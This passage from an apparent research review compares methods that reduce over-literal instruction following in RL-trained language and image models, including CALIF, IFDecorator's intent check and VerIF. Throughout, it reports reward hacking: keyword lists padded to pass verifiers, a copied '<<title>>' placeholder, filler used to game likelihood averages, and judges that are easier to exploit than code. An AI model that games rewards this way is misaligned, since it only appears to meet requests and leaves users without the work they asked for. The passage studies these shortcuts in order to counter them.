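| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | V + 0.1, if V > 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

The lower bound is how natural the model's answer could already be when it was trying to meet the constraints. The upper bound is how natural its answer is without the constraints, since a response that must also meet them shouldn't need to be more predictable than that.

Say the bounds for Dana's message are −1.6 and −1.2, and the prompt requires "rock" three times. The response "rock rock rock" might average −6 and score 1. A proper message that uses the word three times might average −1.4 and score 1.1. A message that repeats one sentence over and over might average −0.3 and score 0.

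Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect, because GRPO rescales it. If all eight responses meet the constraints and half of them receive the bonus, their advantages are 1 and −1 whatever the bonus's size. This probably helps explain why every bonus the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1, preserved quality. However, a bonus of 0.1 can't outweigh a large difference in constraints met. In the example with eight messages, the thoughtful ones would score at most 0.6, while the bare list would score 1. CALIF therefore depends on the model producing some good answers that also meet the constraints, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' larger bonus can favour a good answer that meets fewer.

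On average, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% without lowering quality. That gain is less than half of what training against the verifier alone achieved, but CALIF did better on other instruction-following benchmarks. It beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training beat them in 14. CALIF lost to verifier-only training in only four of the 45, all on format and length, the requirements closest to the training data.

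Both bounds are necessary. Without the lower one, Qwen3-1.7B's quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16, no better than with the verifier alone. Without the upper one, quality fell to 3.51 and the answers became much longer.

Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to responses that a language model judge rated above average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Tülu 3 scored higher on quality than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but it satisfied fewer constraints (26.89% against 29.78%) and did worse on all nine measures from the other benchmarks. The quality comparison favours the judge, because quality was measured with the same instructions the judge was given in training. CALIF also takes less compute, since it needs at most one extra pass through a model that is already in memory.

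CALIF's weakness is that it depends on the starting model. If that model would fill Dana's poem with geology puns anyway, the puns have a normal likelihood and can earn the bonus. CALIF can therefore discourage new habits without removing those the starting model already has, and much of the influence of conspicuous words is already present after pretraining. A model might also exploit the average by surrounding a list of keywords with predictable filler. The published measurements show little sign of this, as responses to Qwen3-1.7B's prompts grew only from 485 to 550 tokens and stayed about as varied as before.

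### An intent check with trip wires

Guo and colleagues ask a judge about intent directly. In their method, *IFDecorator*, a response has to pass three kinds of check:

reward = scripts × criteria × intent check

Each term is 1 or 0. The scripts check requirements such as format and length. A language model, usually Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judges qualities such as style and coherence. For the intent check, the same model infers the purpose of the instruction and judges whether the response achieves it.

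In one of their examples, the model is plainly over-literal. Someone asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the format as `<<title>>`. The model returns `<<title>>`. A script that looks for the brackets accepts this answer, but an intent check should reject it.

Guo and colleagues use *trip wires* to measure how often models take such shortcuts. These are prompts that invite a known shortcut, paired with rules that detect it. The rules look for copied placeholders, dummy list entries, copied section markers and pointless repetition. The results never affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to evade the rules. The researchers report that the intent check reduced the shortcut rate from 14.53% to 7.60%.

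In ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the shortcuts. A judge with 7 billion parameters reduced them almost as well as the one with 32 billion. But training Qwen2.5-7B with the smaller judge lowered its average score on 12 tests of general ability from 66.95 to 64.70, while training with the larger judge left it about the same (67.18).

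The intent check also reduces the gain on IFEval, the standard benchmark. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 72.64 to 83.73. Without the intent check, the score rose to 90.0, but the model took many more shortcuts.

Because the terms are multiplied, a single wrong verdict removes all credit. If the judge wrongly marks Dana's card as needing a rock, the warm card scores 0 however good it is otherwise. The trip wires detect only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A geology pun, for example, would not trigger any of the four rules.

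### Code for counting, a judge for the rest

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, divide the work according to what each checker does well. Code checks length, format and keywords. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, checks constraints on style and content. The reward is the average of the two results:

reward = (code result + judge result) / 2

Each result is 1 only if the response meets every constraint of that kind. A list of keywords that passes the code checks but fails the judge's checks still gets 0.5, whereas IFDecorator would give it 0.

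A preliminary test supports this division. The researchers used pairs in which one response broke a constraint and the other didn't. When the broken constraint concerned length, format or keywords, code identified the better response in 60.6% of pairs and QwQ in 31.5%. For style and content, code managed 13.2% and QwQ 48.1%. (Guessing would get 50%, so ties presumably counted as failures.)

They then trained the version of Tülu 3 saved after supervised fine-tuning, using different checkers:

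| Checker | IFEval | CFBench (a wider range of constraints) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and QwQ | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| QwQ for every constraint | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| QwQ for style and content only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 59.0 |

About 78% of the constraints in the training data concern style or content, so the code-only version left most of them unchecked, which explains its low CFBench score. The IFEval result is more surprising, because IFEval contains only constraints that code can check. The reward rose faster during training when it came only from the judge, and Peng and colleagues suggest that a language model may be easier to exploit than code.

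The judge is also slow. Scoring each batch of 512 responses took about three minutes on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ's verdicts took two minutes on one GPU, but lowered the IFEval score to 80.0.

Training with both checkers raised this model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, so it didn't cause the damage that verifier-only training did. But Pyatkin and colleagues started from the version saved after DPO, which was much better to begin with and so could lose more quality. The score of a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. The judge checks only the constraints stated in the instruction. It can reject a farewell message for lacking the warm tone the prompt asked for, but it doesn't separately assess whether the message would please Dana's team.

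### Weighted rules for pictures

For image generators, *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) replaces a single preference score with up to about 20 written rules, which are the same for every prompt. The rules come from 256 pairs of pictures in which people preferred one picture to the other. A language model that can process pictures explains each preference and turns the explanation into general rules. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then judges how well each picture satisfies each rule.

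A statistical procedure (logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero) keeps the rules that best predict people's choices. The researchers look at the pairs that the surviving rules get wrong, generate new rules from them and repeat the procedure. The reward for a picture is

reward = sum over rules of (weight × probability that the judge answers "yes")

They used this reward to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared the reward with two preference scorers, PickScore and HPSv3 (a successor to HPSv2). The table gives scores on two tests of how well pictures follow prompts.

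| Reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rules from PickScore's data | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The rules did better than the scorer trained on the same kind of data in every column of the results. An older method that gives its rules equal weight came within 0.4 to 3.7 points of these results with the same judge, so the weights and repeated refinement account for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, 30 people picked the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They chose the rule-tuned generator's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The drawback is that training takes more computation,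 because the judge has to answer about 20 questions per picture.

The rules can be read, and some bear directly on Dana's card. One rule learned from PickScore's data is that a picture should "represent prompt keywords as physical, interactive entities within the scene", which would favour the boulder. Another gives mood and lighting priority over literal objects when atmosphere is central to the prompt's intent, which would favour the warm card. Their weights are about 0.29 and 0.43 respectively, so the warm card would come out ahead on these two rules if the judge applied them as described. A developer could also see that the first rule rewards drawing the prompt's words and delete it, whereas an opaque scorer would hide that part of the score.

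Kao and colleagues contrast their method with RubricRL, in which a model writes a new checklist for each prompt. For a prompt about three red apples, the checklist might cover their number, colour and position. Such a checklist can fit the request more closely, but it could also include an over-literal item, such as whether Dana's card shows a rock.

### Rewriting the prompt before generation

*VISTA-Guard*, from Ma and colleagues, changes only the prompt, not the reward or the generator. A language model decides whether the prompt contains a figure of speech that needs clarifying. If so, it identifies the tenor (the thing described) and the vehicle (the thing it is compared to). It then adds instructions to keep the tenor as the subject, leave the vehicle out as an object, and convey the vehicle's qualities through shape, colour, light or mood. When a prompt compared a sunset to wine, one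 generator drew a glass of wine in the foreground. With the added instructions, it drew only a crimson sky.

Across five generators, VISTA-Guard raised the average V-Score from 78.7 to 86.6. The score for leaving out the vehicle rose by 1.08 on a scale of 0 to 3, whereas the general warning had made almost no difference to it. Naming the specific word and its role evidently helps much more than asking for caution.

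By the V-Score formula, a rise of 1.08 in that one score should add 10.8 points, but the total rose by only 7.9, so the combined scores for the tenor, coherence and figurative meaning must have fallen slightly. This is still a good trade-off if the vehicle really was unwanted. VISTA-Guard's instructions tell the language model not to intervene when a prompt is literal or the literal picture is a deliberate joke, but Ma and colleagues report no test on such prompts, where a mistake could remove a rock that somebody wanted.

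### What each remedy relies on

| Remedy | What stands in for the person's intent | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward | A preference model | Constraints and general requests |
| CALIF | The starting model's probabilities | Constraints and answer quality |
| IFDecorator | A language model's view of the purpose | Constraints, general ability and known shortcuts |
| VerIF | A language model's view of stated constraints | Constraints and general ability |
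| AutoRubric-T2I | Rules that predict people's choices | Prompt following and human preference |
| VISTA-Guard | A language model's reading of the figure of speech | Unwanted objects in figurative pictures |

VISTA-Guard is the only one of these methods that its developers tested on figures of speech. Among the methods that change the reward, IFDecorator's trip wires come closest to such a test, since copying a placeholder is a literal mistake. The other results measure general quality, and a model could improve on all of those measures and still make literal mistakes like drawing boulders for Dana.

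None of the studies measured selectivity, so a remedy that suppressed every conspicuous word could look successful. The judges and rules also need the same audit as the scorers they replace, because a preference model that favours longer answers, or a judge that penalises outputs that omit any named object, would bias the new reward.

Developers could also combine two of these ideas by rewriting a figurative prompt for the scorer. The generator would still receive the original sentence about Dana, but the scorer would compare the picture with a plain description of a warm card for a dependable colleague. The description should leave out "rock", because CLIPScore and PickScore don't reliably handle negations such as "no rock". None of these studies tried this. Rewriting errors would also do more harm, since a misreading that now spoils one picture would be rewarded throughout training.
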